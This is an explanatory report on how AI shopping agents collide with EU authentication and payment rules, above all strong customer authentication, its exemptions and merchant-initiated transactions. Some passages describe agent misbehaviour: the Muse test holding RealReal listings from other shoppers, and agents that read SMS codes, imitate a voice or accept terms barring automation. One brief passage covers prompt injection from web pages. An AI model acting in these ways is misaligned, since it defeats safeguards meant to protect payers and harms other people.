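# Human-presence and authentication rules that AI agents collide with

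## Where the law expects a person to act

Most rules on buying, paying and signing date from a time when only a person could do those things. A human-presence rule is a legal or contractual rule that requires, or assumes, that a person acts at the moment something takes effect, whether that is an order, a payment, a consent or a signature. AI agents now take these actions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps for a person, such as finding and buying a product. Older automation, like a standing order at a bank, executes a task that somebody has fully defined, while an agent also takes part in the decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke draws this distinction in *Agentic Payments* (2026). Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), lists payments among the actions that agents may carry out autonomously.

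Suppose a customer in the EU tells an agent one evening to buy size 42 running shoes when the price drops below €120, and then goes to sleep. During the night, an online shop cuts the price of a suitable pair to €115. The agent finds the offer within minutes and starts to buy the shoes.

### The purchase, step by step

A cookie notice covers the shop's page. EU law requires the visitor's consent before the shop stores cookies it does not strictly need, and the notice collects that consent with a click. The agent has to click something or work around the notice, which the customer never sees.

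Next the agent logs in to the customer's account. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, that most online services treat whoever uses an account as the person making the request. Solicitors, carers and accountants already act for other people, but they mostly use specialist routes to do so.

Customers tick a box before checkout to confirm that they have read and accept the terms. Some sites' terms forbid or restrict automated access. If an agent ticks the box on one of these sites, it accepts, in the customer's name, a contract that its own visit may breach.

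EU consumer law requires online shops to label the order button so that customers understand that pressing it means paying. When an agent presses the button, the label may go unseen by the customer it is meant to protect.

The last step is the payment, which involves more parties. The payer is the customer, the merchant is the shop, and the issuer is the bank or other firm that gave the customer the card. The merchant's payment service provider (PSP), a bank or other regulated firm, collects card payments for the shop. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between that PSP and the issuer and sets the rules that both follow. The AI agent, which has no role of its own in this arrangement, submits the card details. The merchant's PSP then sends a request across the network, and the issuer approves or declines it.

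EU and UK rules generally require strong customer authentication (SCA), a check of the payer with at least two independent elements, when the payer starts an electronic payment. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the traditional version of this check assumes a human who enters a PIN, provides a biometric or responds to a push notification. If an agent tries to buy shoes and the customer doesn't respond to the notification, the purchase fails, even though it has passed four earlier points where nobody noticed that the customer was missing.

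### Three ways an agent can work

How many of those points cause trouble depends on how the agent works. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent prepares the purchase and the person pays. Google offers a version of this in the US for selected merchants. The shopper sets a target price and, when the price falls that far, gets a notification linking to a page with the product, delivery address and payment method. The software waits for the shopper to tap a button, then goes to the merchant's site, compares the price with the amount the shopper authorised, and buys. If the product sells out or the price rises between the tap and the purchase, the purchase fails. If the notification arrives at night, the offer may be gone by the time the shopper sees it in the morning.

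Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the US in September 2026, keeps working after the user closes the app, but it too stops for approval before making a purchase (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Stripe, the payments company that supplies its wallet, has the consumer approve the total in the chat. At shops that do not accept Stripe's checkout service, Muse then pays with a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

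An agent can also act in the person's own logged-in browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that can click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a similar feature. The shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer because, as Loosemore notes, it may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals from both.

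The companies that make these tools have also built in points where the user takes over. Google's agent may hand over to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, and Anthropic's leaves purchases waiting for the user. Google's agent can use the user's own browser only while the computer is awake. If the user shuts the laptop, the task may move to a remote browser, where it stops when a site requires a login.

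The shoe customer wants to give an agent instructions and have it act on them later, alone. Amazon offers this to US customers as part of its assistant, Alexa for Shopping. A shopper can tell it to buy a T-shirt when it costs $15 or less, and the assistant checks the price regularly and completes the purchase with the shopper's default payment method. Modern Retail tried the function for *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, when the assistant was still called Rufus. The shopper had to confirm the price and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy" in advance, and then had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. Amazon has an easier task than an agent that looks for shoes across independent shops, because for goods in its own store it runs both the agent and the shop and already holds the customer's card details.

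Visa expects customers to move gradually from approving each purchase to letting the agent buy alone. In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said customers would at first still get a request to approve most transactions. He suggested that after a thousand of these requests, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

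### How much agents buy

Autonomous agents made under 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026), although Adobe measured 91% more AI-generated traffic to US retail sites than a year earlier. People were using AI to look for products and then buying them themselves.

Agents that stop for approval are more widely used. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. More than a quarter of Muse users shopped with it, and the average purchase was over $200. Muse asks before it buys, so its popularity is compatible with the tiny share of autonomous purchases.

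Osborne Clarke still described the European deployments as pilots in March 2026. By October, Visa had announced live agent transactions involving more than 30 European issuers and merchants, according to the payments writer David Birch in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026).

The law is probably not the main limit on AI shopping agents so far. In a survey cited in Wahba (2026), *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Their distrust has some basis. When Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips led to a purchase that met the shopper's needs or to a suitable suggestion.

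### Identity, intention, attention and humanity

A person's presence at the keyboard used to establish several things at once, so drafters of the rules seldom had to specify which ones they cared about. Birch explains that merchants used to need to know whether the buyer was the rightful cardholder. Now they need to know which agent placed the order, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to do so. Those questions concern identity (it is you) and intention (you want this). Presence has also stood for attention (you saw the terms) and humanity (you are not a bot).

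A shop's login only needs to establish identity. The password connects the visitor to an account but does not show whether the account holder wants to buy anything or has read anything. It is also weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, rather than as proof that a human performed the action.

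Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that when a customer disputes a purchase, Visa would go on asking whether the consumer really intended to make it and whether the merchant processed it correctly. A customer who was asleep at the time of purchase can still have intended it, and the instruction given that evening is evidence of this, but only as far as its wording is clear. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, the amount and the timing. The shoe customer set a maximum price, left the timing to a price cut, and named no shop. Even the maximum is ambiguous, because it could apply to the shoes alone or to the total charge. Google's price tracking, for example, compares the target with the item's price, without shipping or taxes. Shoes at €115 with €7 for delivery are under €120 by that measure, but over it if delivery is included.

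The label on the order button is meant to make buyers notice that a click costs money. It works equally well when the shop does not know the buyer's name. If an agent presses the button, the shop has displayed the label correctly, but no consumer has read it.

A CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep software out, tests only whether the user is human, so a thief with a stolen card can pass it and the rightful cardholder's agent is supposed to fail. According to Loosemore, more elaborate bot defences can spot suspicious or unusually busy traffic, but they also cannot tell whether a legitimate customer sent the software.

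Considering these four separately is more useful than noting only that nobody was there for the shoe purchase. If the agent has kept a record of its instructions, that record is good evidence of intention. The evidence of identity is second-hand, since it depends on a login or card that the customer handed over earlier. No person attended to the shop's terms, and the agent can never supply humanity.

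Some rules combine several of the four, which makes them harder to delegate. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes SCA as requiring the payer to pass the two-element check and to learn the amount and the payee. One tap on a phone used to do both. The article raises the question of whether, with an agent in between, the check concerns the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority.

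### Rules that require a person and rules that assumed one

If a shop's terms bar all automated access, only a human may visit. An agent that visits breaches the terms, even if the customer wants it to visit and it follows its instructions faithfully. Other rules were written with only human users in mind but never mention a person, so an agent can comply with them fully.

The RealReal, a second-hand luxury shop, provided an example of the latter in October 2026. When a shopper puts an item in their cart, nobody else can buy it for 20 minutes. Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, asked Muse to put ten new listings in the cart without meaning to buy any of them. According to EconoTimes' account of the test, *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026), the agent put the listings back in the cart whenever the holds expired, keeping them from other shoppers for hours.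 The 20-minute limit works fairly well on people because they lose interest or go to sleep, so the rule depends on limited human patience without mentioning it.

A rule that requires a human act can therefore stop a purchase that the customer plainly wanted, and somebody then has to change the rule, find an exception to it or ask the customer to act. If the rule only assumes a human act, the agent can proceed, but the protection may be lost, as it is when software accepts terms that no one has read. A regulator or a court then has to decide whether complying with the wording is enough.

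It is not always clear whether a rule requires a person to act or only assumes that one will, and the payment check is the most important doubtful case. Solicitors Journal observes that many of the methods in use presuppose direct human involvement, but that doesn't establish whether the law requires it. Freshfields suggests that a customer could complete the check in advance and the agent could then present a token, limited in time and scope, that attests to it. If that satisfies the law, the rule only assumes that the payer will be present when the payment goes through; otherwise, it requires the payer's presence. The EU has no special regime for agents, as Osborne Clarke notes, so the answer has to come from existing payment rules, chiefly the payment services directive of 2015 (PSD2) and the technical standards on SCA made under it.

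## How strong customer authentication checks for the payer

Article 97 of PSD2 (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) requires a payment service provider to apply strong customer authentication when the payer accesses a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that could create a risk of fraud. The shoe customer's agent could therefore face the check before it tries to buy anything, if it logs in to the bank to see the balance. Some payments are exempt and others fall outside the rule, as the next section explains.

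### Two elements of three kinds

PSD2 sorts the evidence into three kinds. Knowledge is "something only the user knows", such as a password or a PIN. Possession is something only the user has, usually a phone. Inherence is something the user is, in practice a fingerprint, a face or a voice. The two elements that a provider checks must be independent, so that breaking one does not weaken the other. The number, expiry date and security code printed on a card are of little use here, because anyone who has handled the card can read them. An agent with only a saved card therefore has no evidence to submit for the check.

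The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets technical standards under PSD2, requires a successful check to produce an authentication code that the provider may accept only once. The provider must make sure that nobody can forge the code or work out a new one from an old one. It must also block further attempts, temporarily or permanently, after at most five failures in a row. A person who has forgotten a password may well give up before then, but an agent that retries automatically could lock its owner out in seconds.

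The payer's PSP, which for a card is the issuer, is responsible for running the check. Article 97 refers only to "a payment service provider", but the check uses credentials that a provider has given to its own customer, and a shop cannot verify them. The law firm Ashurst, in *AI Powered Payment Agents*, likewise expects the payer's PSP to authenticate the payer when an agent starts a payment. A shop can ask its customers to log in with a fingerprint, and an AI company can do the same before it lets anyone use its agent, but neither step relieves the issuer of its duty.

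The UK kept the rule when it left the EU, so the description above also applies there. But the UK and EU standards can now diverge. The UK government's legislation website publishes a separate UK version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which includes changes in force up to 31 May 2026.

### A card payment with 3-D Secure

The law does not prescribe a technology. For online card payments, issuers mostly use 3-D Secure, a messaging standard maintained by EMVCo, which the large card networks own. Suppose that, while the customer is still awake, the agent finds the shoes for €109 at shop A and submits the card details.

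Shop A, or a firm working for it, sends an authentication request through the card network to the issuer. The request contains the amount, the shop's name, and details of the purchase and the device, such as the delivery address, the type of browser and the IP address.

The issuer's software uses this information to assess the risk. The Delegated Regulation requires providers to compare transactions with the customer's normal behaviour and to look for stolen credentials, known types of fraud and signs of malware. An agent working from a remote browser may look risky because the device is unfamiliar and the connection comes from a data centre. Freshfields points out that an agent can also legitimately send payment requests in quick succession, a pattern that usually means someone has taken over the account and that triggers alerts in many fraud systems. If the risk is low and an exemption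 applies, the issuer can let the purchase through without contacting the customer. Otherwise it sends the customer a challenge.

The challenge typically appears in the bank's app as a message asking the customer to approve a payment of €109.00 to shop A. The customer touches the fingerprint sensor. The phone compares the print with the one it has stored and, if they match, signs the reply with a secret key stored on the phone. That one touch gives evidence of both inherence and possession. A customer without the app might instead enter a password and a code from a text message, which are evidence of knowledge and possession.

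The issuer then sends the result back. If the customer passed, the result includes a cryptographic value for this purchase, which the merchant's PSP attaches to the payment request. The issuer must still approve the payment, and may decline it if the account is short of money. The merchant never sees the fingerprint or password and learns only that the customer passed the issuer's check.

### One amount and one payee

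Two valid elements are not enough for a remote payment such as an online purchase. PSD2 also requires dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to one amount and one payee. Article 5 of the Delegated Regulation sets out what providers have to ensure:

- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when initiating the transaction.
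- The code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Providers must also protect the information they display to the payer against tampering, from the moment they generate the code until the payer uses it.

These requirements guard against theft that a fingerprint alone would not stop. Malware on a customer's computer can wait until the customer approves €109 to a shoe shop, then change the payment to €900 for somebody else. A fingerprint would only show that the right person was present and approved something. Dynamic linking makes the approval valid only for the payment the customer saw.

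Tying the approval to one amount and payee also makes it useless for a better offer. Suppose the customer approves €109 to shop A and goes to bed. Before completing the order, the agent finds the same shoes for €99 at shop B. The customer would save €10, but the code does not cover the new purchase. Changing only the amount or only the payee would also have required a new approval. In practice, shop B sends the issuer its own 3-D Secure request, the issuer has no matching approval, and the customer gets another message. The agent can then buy the €109 pair, or wait until morning and risk losing both offers.

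Article 5 has no exception for changes in the customer's favour. An exception for any such change would be risky because a fraudulent shop could advertise the shoes for €99. Software can easily verify that a price has fallen, but a change of payee is much harder to judge. The issuer knows the amount and the shop's name, but it generally doesn't know whether shop B is selling the same shoes or has any to sell. An exception limited to lower prices at the same shop would carry less risk.

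The Delegated Regulation allows two less rigid arrangements. If a payer consents to a batch of remote payments, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees, so the payer could approve shoes from shop A and socks from shop B together. If the final amount of a card payment is unknown when the payer consents, as with a hotel deposit, the code covers the sum that the payer allows the issuer to block. Both arrangements still require the payer to specify the payee, which the customer did not do when asking for shoes under €120 from any shop.

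### Whether an agent can supply the elements

Under PSD2's definition, a password must be something only the user knows. An agent can store a password and type it correctly every time, but once a customer has given it to the agent, and perhaps to the company that runs the agent, the password no longer meets that definition. The agent cannot count as the user, because PSD2 defines a user as a natural or legal person.

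Customers who share a password may also be breaking a duty of their own. Ashurst notes that PSD2 requires customers to take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and that this duty affects their right to a refund. Contracts with card issuers commonly forbid sharing credentials with third parties. Under the Delegated Regulation, providers must reduce the risk that unauthorised parties learn a customer's credentials. The bank has not agreed to treat an agent as authorised, though the customer who chose it may see it that way.

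Whether an agent can pass the possession check depends more on where it runs. An agent on a company's server has no phone, but if the customer lets it read their text messages, it can pick up a code meant to prove that the customer is holding their phone. The provider then receives the right code, but the code no longer proves this. Copying the phone's secret key to the server would be more direct, but the Delegated Regulation requires measures to prevent possession elements from being replicated, and banking apps generally keep such keys where other software cannot extract them.

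An agent that runs on the customer's phone is a harder case because the customer does possess the phone. The Delegated Regulation addresses part of the problem. Providers must limit the damage from a compromised multi-purpose device, such as a phone, for example by running the authentication software in a separate secure environment. An agent that can operate every app on the phone tests how well that separation works.

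Inherence is the clearest of the three. The agent has no fingerprint. It can make the phone ask for the customer's, but the customer has to provide it. The agent might imitate the customer's voice well enough to fool a weak system, but that would be a successful attack on the check. The Delegated Regulation requires providers to make it very unlikely that an unauthorised party is accepted as the payer.

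Even where an agent can pass on two elements, they may no longer be independent. If an agent has both the customer's password and access to the customer's text messages, an attacker who takes control of the agent gets both at once. Freshfields lists deceptive prompts that manipulate an agent into misusing its tools among the new methods of attack, and a malicious web page could contain one. The bank may have designed the two elements to be separate, without knowing that the customer has given both to the same agent.

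The law therefore treats two agents differently even if they buy the same shoes. The first agent fills the basket, enters the delivery address and stops. The issuer then contacts the customer, who sees the amount and the shop and approves the payment with a fingerprint. This is compliant because the customer has supplied both elements and the agent has handled neither. Several of the products in the previous section work in a similar way. The second agent has the password and reads the text message. Its purchase may look identical in the issuer's records, but nobody has checked for the payer. Ashurst suggests designing services so that the agent never receives payment credentials, or receives them only as tokens.

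An agent that pays by bank transfer faces the same problem, because PSD2 also applies dynamic linking to payments made through a payment initiation service, a regulated service that starts a transfer from the customer's account at another provider. Ashurst also asks whether the company operating such an agent would need authorisation to provide this service.

### Whether the payer has to act each time

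The shoe customer wants an agent that falls between these two. The customer would pass a check in the evening, and the agent would use proof of that check overnight, without ever having the customer's password or phone. Lawyers disagree about how far the current rules allow this.

In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the lawyer David Tilbury argues most confidently that firms can meet the current requirements with agents, though he accepts that SCA's elements often require a human to be present. A consumer could complete SCA on a device when signing up for the service, which could authorise the agent to act from then on. Alternatively, the agent could make later payments with tokenised credentials from an initial authentication.

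Freshfields is more cautious about the legal effect of its token proposal, described in the previous section. It says that none of the current rules explicitly covers authentication initiated by something other than a human, so firms may need to ask regulators for guidance. Ashurst also expects tokens to help, though it describes the authentication elements as generally based on human interaction. None of the three law firms argues outright that a person must act at every payment. They differ mainly in how easily they think existing law can accommodate an earlier check.

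PSD2 offers some support for Pinsent Masons' view. Its definition of a payment transaction includes one initiated "by the payer or on his behalf", which allows for payments that the payer does not initiate personally. Its definition of authentication covers verifying either the user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument, and a well-designed token could be evidence of valid use. Companies can also be payers, and a person always has to act for them. None of this was written with AI agents in mind, but it makes it difficult to read the directive as requiring the payer to initiate every payment personally.

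The rules seem to allow a delay between the customer's approval and the agent's payment. The Delegated Regulation requires customers to be logged out of an online account after five minutes without activity, but Articles 4 and 5 set no deadline for using an authentication code to pay. The customer could plausibly approve €109 to shop A at ten in the evening and have the agent complete that purchase at three in the morning, if the card network's time limits allow it.

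Dynamic linking weakens the argument for an earlier check. The code must match an amount and a payee "agreed to by the payer when initiating the transaction", and the provider must have made the payer aware of both. When a customer signs up for an agent, nobody knows which shop it will choose or what the shoes will cost. A token from that day can show who the customer is, but not that the customer agreed to pay €99 to shop B. A price limit of €120 is not enough, because it is neither a specific amount nor a payee.

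The better reading is therefore that a person must approve the particular payment in advance but need not be present when the money moves. Proof traceable to the payer is enough for a purchase that the customer has seen. If the agent has yet to find the purchase, the payment must qualify for an exemption or fall outside the rule. Pinsent Masons and Ashurst also consider those routes, which suggests that neither expects tokens alone to solve the problem.

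### What the new regulation keeps

The EU is slowly replacing these provisions. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament must still hold its second reading before the regulation can be signed and published. The chair of the Parliament's economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments. According to *Ue*, a report on the vote by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the regulation's provisions will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication. PSD2's version of the check will therefore remain in force until at least mid-2028.

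The final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the basic design of strong customer authentication. It requires two or more elements of the same three kinds, and Article 85 requires providers to link a remote payment to "a specific amount and a specific payee". If the shoe customer approves €109 to shop A under the PSR, the agent still cannot use that approval to pay €99 to shop B.

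Article 85(12) changes which elements may be combined. The two elements must belong to different categories, but a provider may use two inherence elements, such as a face and a fingerprint, if it demonstrates to its national authority that they remain fully independent and that the procedure is highly secure. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, must issue guidelines on judging their independence. The exception doesn't help agents, because a bank that uses it would require two things that only the customer's body can provide, whereas an agent might have obtained a password. An agent that hands authentication over to the customer would work as before.

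The PSR also gives more detail on when the check is required. PSD2 refers to any remote action that may carry a risk of fraud, and the PSR adds examples, including ordering a new tokenised payment instrument remotely and raising a spending limit. A customer who sets up a tokenised card for an agent would therefore have to pass the check, and pass it again to increase what the agent may spend. The customer is likely to be available when delegating to the agent, but these checks do not remove the separate check on each payment.

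If an outside technology company provides and verifies the elements, Article 87 requires the payer's PSP to have an outsourcing agreement with that company. For an AI company's own fingerprint check to count as strong customer authentication, the issuer would need such an agreement and would have to oversee the company's work under the EBA's technical standards. It would not be enough for the company to tell the issuer that the customer had passed.

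The PSR also requires banks to accommodate customers who struggle with the check. Banks must offer more than one method, generally without making customers depend on a smartphone, and support anyone who needs help. People with disabilities could benefit greatly from an agent that does their shopping. Article 88 would entitle them to an authentication method adapted to their situation, but it has no provision for letting software authenticate in their place.

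The duty to make the payer aware of the amount and payee may be easier to adapt than the rest, because it appears in Article 5 of the Delegated Regulation and not in the articles of PSD2 or the PSR that require the check. The EBA must draft new technical standards within a year of the PSR's entry into force, and could use them to specify when and how a customer who uses an agent has to receive that information. It could not use them to drop the link to a specific amount and payee, because the PSR itself requires it.

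## When a payment can go through without a fresh check

An agent can lawfully pay for something the customer has not seen if the payment qualifies for an exemption from strong customer authentication or falls outside the rule because the merchant initiates it. Lawmakers did not design either route for AI agents, and each allows some agent purchases while stopping others that look much the same.

Chapter III of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation sets out the exemptions from strong customer authentication. Recital 17 allows providers to run the check anyway whenever they choose, so an agent cannot count on a payment going through without it.

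### Small purchases and familiar shops

An issuer may skip the check for a remote payment of up to €30, but it must also apply a running limit of either €100 in total or five payments in a row since the customer last passed a check. An agent that orders coffee for €18 and printer paper for €12 can use this exemption until payments reach the limit, and then the issuer asks the customer for a check. If the customer passes a check for their own purchase in the meantime, the count starts again. The customer may use the card at many shops and only the issuer sees every payment, so the agent cannot tell which purchase will trigger a check.

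The shoes cost more than three times the limit. The Commission set the limit low because, as it reasoned in recital 12, online purchases are slightly riskier when the buyer is not physically present.

A customer can also ask the issuer to keep a list of trusted payees. Adding a shop requires a full check, but later payments to that shop can go through without one, whatever the amount. This nearly solves the problem of the cheaper offer. If the shoe customer lists shops A and B in the evening, the agent can buy the €99 pair instead of the €109 pair at three in the morning.

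The list shows which shops the customer trusts, but not how much the customer wants to spend. The €120 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, so the issuer has no reason to stop a €400 purchase at shop A unless it looks like fraud. Issuers do not have to offer such a list, and the customer has to know the shops in advance. If the agent finds a better price at shop C, it cannot add shop C itself.

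The exemption for recurring payments covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as a subscription. The customer passes the check when setting up or changing the series. An agent could keep a €15 monthly coffee order going, but if the roaster raises the price to €16, the customer must pass a new check. An agent that restocks a household for a different amount each week can't use this exemption, even if it always buys from the same supermarket.

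Many corporate payments go through dedicated processes that, according to recital 13, already guarantee the level of security the check is meant to achieve. Providers can skip the check for these payments if the national authority agrees and the processes are open only to payers who are not consumers. This exemption might cover a company's purchasing agent, but it would not cover an identical agent working for a consumer.

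Anonymous payment instruments, such as some prepaid cards, are not subject to the check, because the provider has no known customer to authenticate. Anti-money-laundering rules limit these instruments to small sums.

### Purchases that look safe

The most promising exemption for the shoes is transaction risk analysis. A provider may skip the check for a larger remote payment if its fraud rate is low enough and nothing about the payment looks suspicious. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) sets the maximum fraud rate for each size of payment.

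| Payment up to | Fraud rate, cards | Fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The exemption is not available for payments above €500. Article 19, in *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, defines a provider's fraud rate for each type of remote payment as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type, over a rolling quarter.

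Suppose a PSP handles €200 million of online card payments in a quarter and €200,000 of that is fraudulent, a fraud rate of 0.10%. It can skip the check for the €99 shoes at shop B but not for the €109 pair at shop A, because €109 falls in the next band, where the rate may not exceed 0.06%. To exempt both pairs, the PSP would have to cut fraud to €120,000. A €5 delivery charge would raise the cheaper pair to €104 and put it in the higher band. If the agent pays by bank transfer, the provider needs a rate of 0.015% or less to skip the check even for €99.

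Either the issuer or the merchant's PSP can apply this exemption to a card payment. In the EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, a questioner describes each provider as relying on its own fraud rate, regardless of the other's. An agent buying the same shoes with the same card may therefore avoid a check at one shop but not at another, because the shops use different payment firms. The issuer can still require a check even if the merchant's PSP applies the exemption.

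The EBA has also said that the fraud rate covers payments that went through the check as well as exempt ones. A provider cannot count agents' purchases separately. If they led to a lot of fraud, the provider could lose the exemption for customers who do their own shopping too, so it has a reason to be strict with agents until it knows how much fraud they involve.

As well as having a low fraud rate, the provider must find nothing abnormal in its real-time analysis of the payer's spending or behaviour, the device or software, and the payer's location. An agent on a remote server could fail all of these checks the first time it is used. A fraud model could learn that a particular customer regularly shops through an agent, and the wording does not require normal behaviour to be human behaviour. The PSR may make this learning harder, because Article 83 of the Council of the European Union's April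 compromise text limits the data that the payer's PSP may use to a fixed list, which includes the payer's typical behaviour, the connection and the device. The list has no entry for software that acts for the payer or for the instructions it received, although an issuer might fit some of this under "transaction information".

When an agent buys something away from the shop's own site, it may also be unclear who should apply an exemption, whether for low risk, low value or a trusted payee (Payment Expert, 2025). Normally the merchant's PSP can request an exemption using data from the shop's checkout page. If the order arrives from elsewhere, the shop may have less data to pass on, and the company behind the agent usually isn't a PSP, so it cannot apply an exemption itself. If nobody requests one, the issuer may well message the customer to authenticate, even in the middle of the night. Payment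 Expert predicts more friction and fewer completed sales, and describes similar uncertainty in Japan and Australia, where requirements to use 3-D Secure are expanding.

### When the merchant starts the payment

A phone company that charges a customer's card every month does not ask the customer to approve each bill. Each charge is a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), which the merchant triggers under a standing mandate, the payer's legal permission to collect payments, with no action by the payer at that moment. Strong customer authentication applies to payments that the payer initiates, so an MIT falls outside it, whatever the amount. If an agent's purchases counted as MITs, the shoe customer would not need to be present for any of them.

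PSD2 does not define MITs, but the PSR will, and its wording is close to final. The Parliament's economic committee approved the negotiated text on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council's position followed on 29 October, and the Parliament's second reading is still to come. The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months later. If the EU published it on 1 February 2027, for example, the new definition would apply from 21 November 2028.

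The October position renumbers the articles. The definition of an MIT was Article 3(56) in the compromise text of 17 April and is now Article 3(67), while the main article on strong customer authentication has gone from 85 to 91. The definition has four parts:

- The payer has given the payee a mandate to place an order for one payment or a series.
- The payee uses a particular payment instrument, such as a card, that the payer could also use to place orders.
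- The mandate is based on an agreement between the payer and the payee for products or services.
- The payer does not need to take a specific action to trigger each payment.

Article 85(2) of the April text, now Article 91(2), adds that a payment initiated by the payee is exempt from the check only if it happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". The phone bill easily meets this condition. The customer has already signed a contract with the phone company and given it permission to charge the card, and does nothing when the bill falls due.

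Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that an agent's purchase generally doesn't qualify as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). A customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment, so the payer initiated it, whichever software places the order. The definition also requires the payer to give the payee a mandate under an agreement between them, but the customer's permission typically goes to the agent. A customer who asks an agent to buy shoes, for example, may have no agreement with any shop when giving the instruction.

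Berryman has the stronger argument. The PSR separates payment orders placed by the payer "or on his behalf" from those placed by the payee or on the payee's behalf. Recital 13a of PSD3, the directive that accompanies the PSR, draws a similar line in the Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026). An agent that shops for a customer acts on the payer's behalf, however long it waits. This applies to the shoe purchase even though the customer did nothing that night and a price cut triggered the payment hours after the instruction. Similar words in PSD2 support the view that a payer need not initiate every payment personally. But they also make the agent's order the payer's order, which counts against treating the payment as an MIT.

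The 3-D Secure standard, however, lets the merchant's side send a request while the cardholder is absent, and one of the available codes, "Other payment", can cover an agent's purchase. Berryman notes that the code only records what the sender calls the payment and does not decide its legal status. He asked issuers and PSPs whether they were already receiving agents' purchases labelled as merchant-initiated, so he evidently thought it possible, but his question doesn't show how common this is.

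Firms that label payments as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) today can at least point out that PSD2 doesn't define the term. That defence will weaken under the PSR, which defines MITs because, according to its recital 108, market participants understand them in different ways and sometimes rely on them abusively.

### Standing mandates to the merchant

Berryman sees one way to use MITs for agent purchases, in which the customer gives a standing mandate to the merchant itself. For example, Shop A could offer a price alert that also buys. The customer authorises the shop to charge the card up to €120 if the size 42 shoes drop below that price. If the customer sets this up remotely and a PSP is involved, Article 85(5) of the April text, now Article 91(3), requires strong customer authentication during setup. When the price drops overnight, the shop's own software detects the change and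 takes the payment. Amazon's automatic purchases in the US work much like this for goods in its own store, and there would be a good argument for treating payments through a similar EU service as merchant-initiated.

The customer's agent could find the shop and help set up the mandate, but it would have to stay out of the payment. If it told the shop to take the payment, it would be acting on the customer's behalf, so the payer would be involved again.

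Standing mandates are reasonable for buying printer ink or groceries from a regular supplier, but poorly suited to searching across shops. To buy one pair of shoes, the customer might have to authorize a dozen merchants to charge the card, which could easily be riskier than authorizing a single agent with a spending limit.

The company that runs the agent could instead become the payee. It would buy the shoes with its own money and charge the customer's card under a mandate, so the same company would hold the mandate and receive the payment. This would answer Berryman's objection about who holds the mandate, but not the objection that a customer who requests a particular purchase has triggered it. The company might also take on a seller's duties or need a payments licence. The PSR excludes certain payments made through a commercial agent, a person or firm authorised to negotiate or conclude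 purchases for only the buyer or only the seller. The EBA must issue guidelines on this exclusion, which could matter to companies that shop for their users.

Agents may be able to use direct debits more freely. The payee initiates these too, and Article 85(6) of the April text requires strong customer authentication for a remote mandate only if the payer's own PSP is directly involved in setting it up. Some shops let customers enter an account number at checkout and agree to a debit without involving their bank at that stage. An agent could fill in that form, although contract law determines whether it could give the mandate in the customer's name. The test of whether the payer was involved applies to all payments that a payee initiates, so Berryman's objection about the trigger might apply here as well. Under recital 109, only direct debits carry an unconditional right to a refund, so a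 shop may hesitate to accept them from a stranger.

Telephone orders also don't need the check, as long as the payer's PSP authenticates the payment in some other way. The PSR defines these as orders that the payer places by means other than "electronic platforms or devices", and recital 108 requires the order to be placed non-digitally. If an agent running on a server called shop A and read out the card number in a synthetic voice, the order probably wouldn't qualify, even if a person answered the phone.

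### Bank transfers on agreed terms

Article 85a of the PSR's April text creates another route for credit transfers. The payer's bank may make one or several recurring transfers without a fresh check if the payee requests them under an agreement with the payer. This agreement must set the frequency and amounts of the transfers and, if the amounts can vary, the circumstances in which they do. The payer must also have agreed with the bank, using strong customer authentication, that the bank will make transfers in line with those terms. The transfers must then require no further action from the payer. Refund rules similar to those for MITs apply. According to Recital 109a, the route is meant to put bank transfers on an equal footing with other payment methods.

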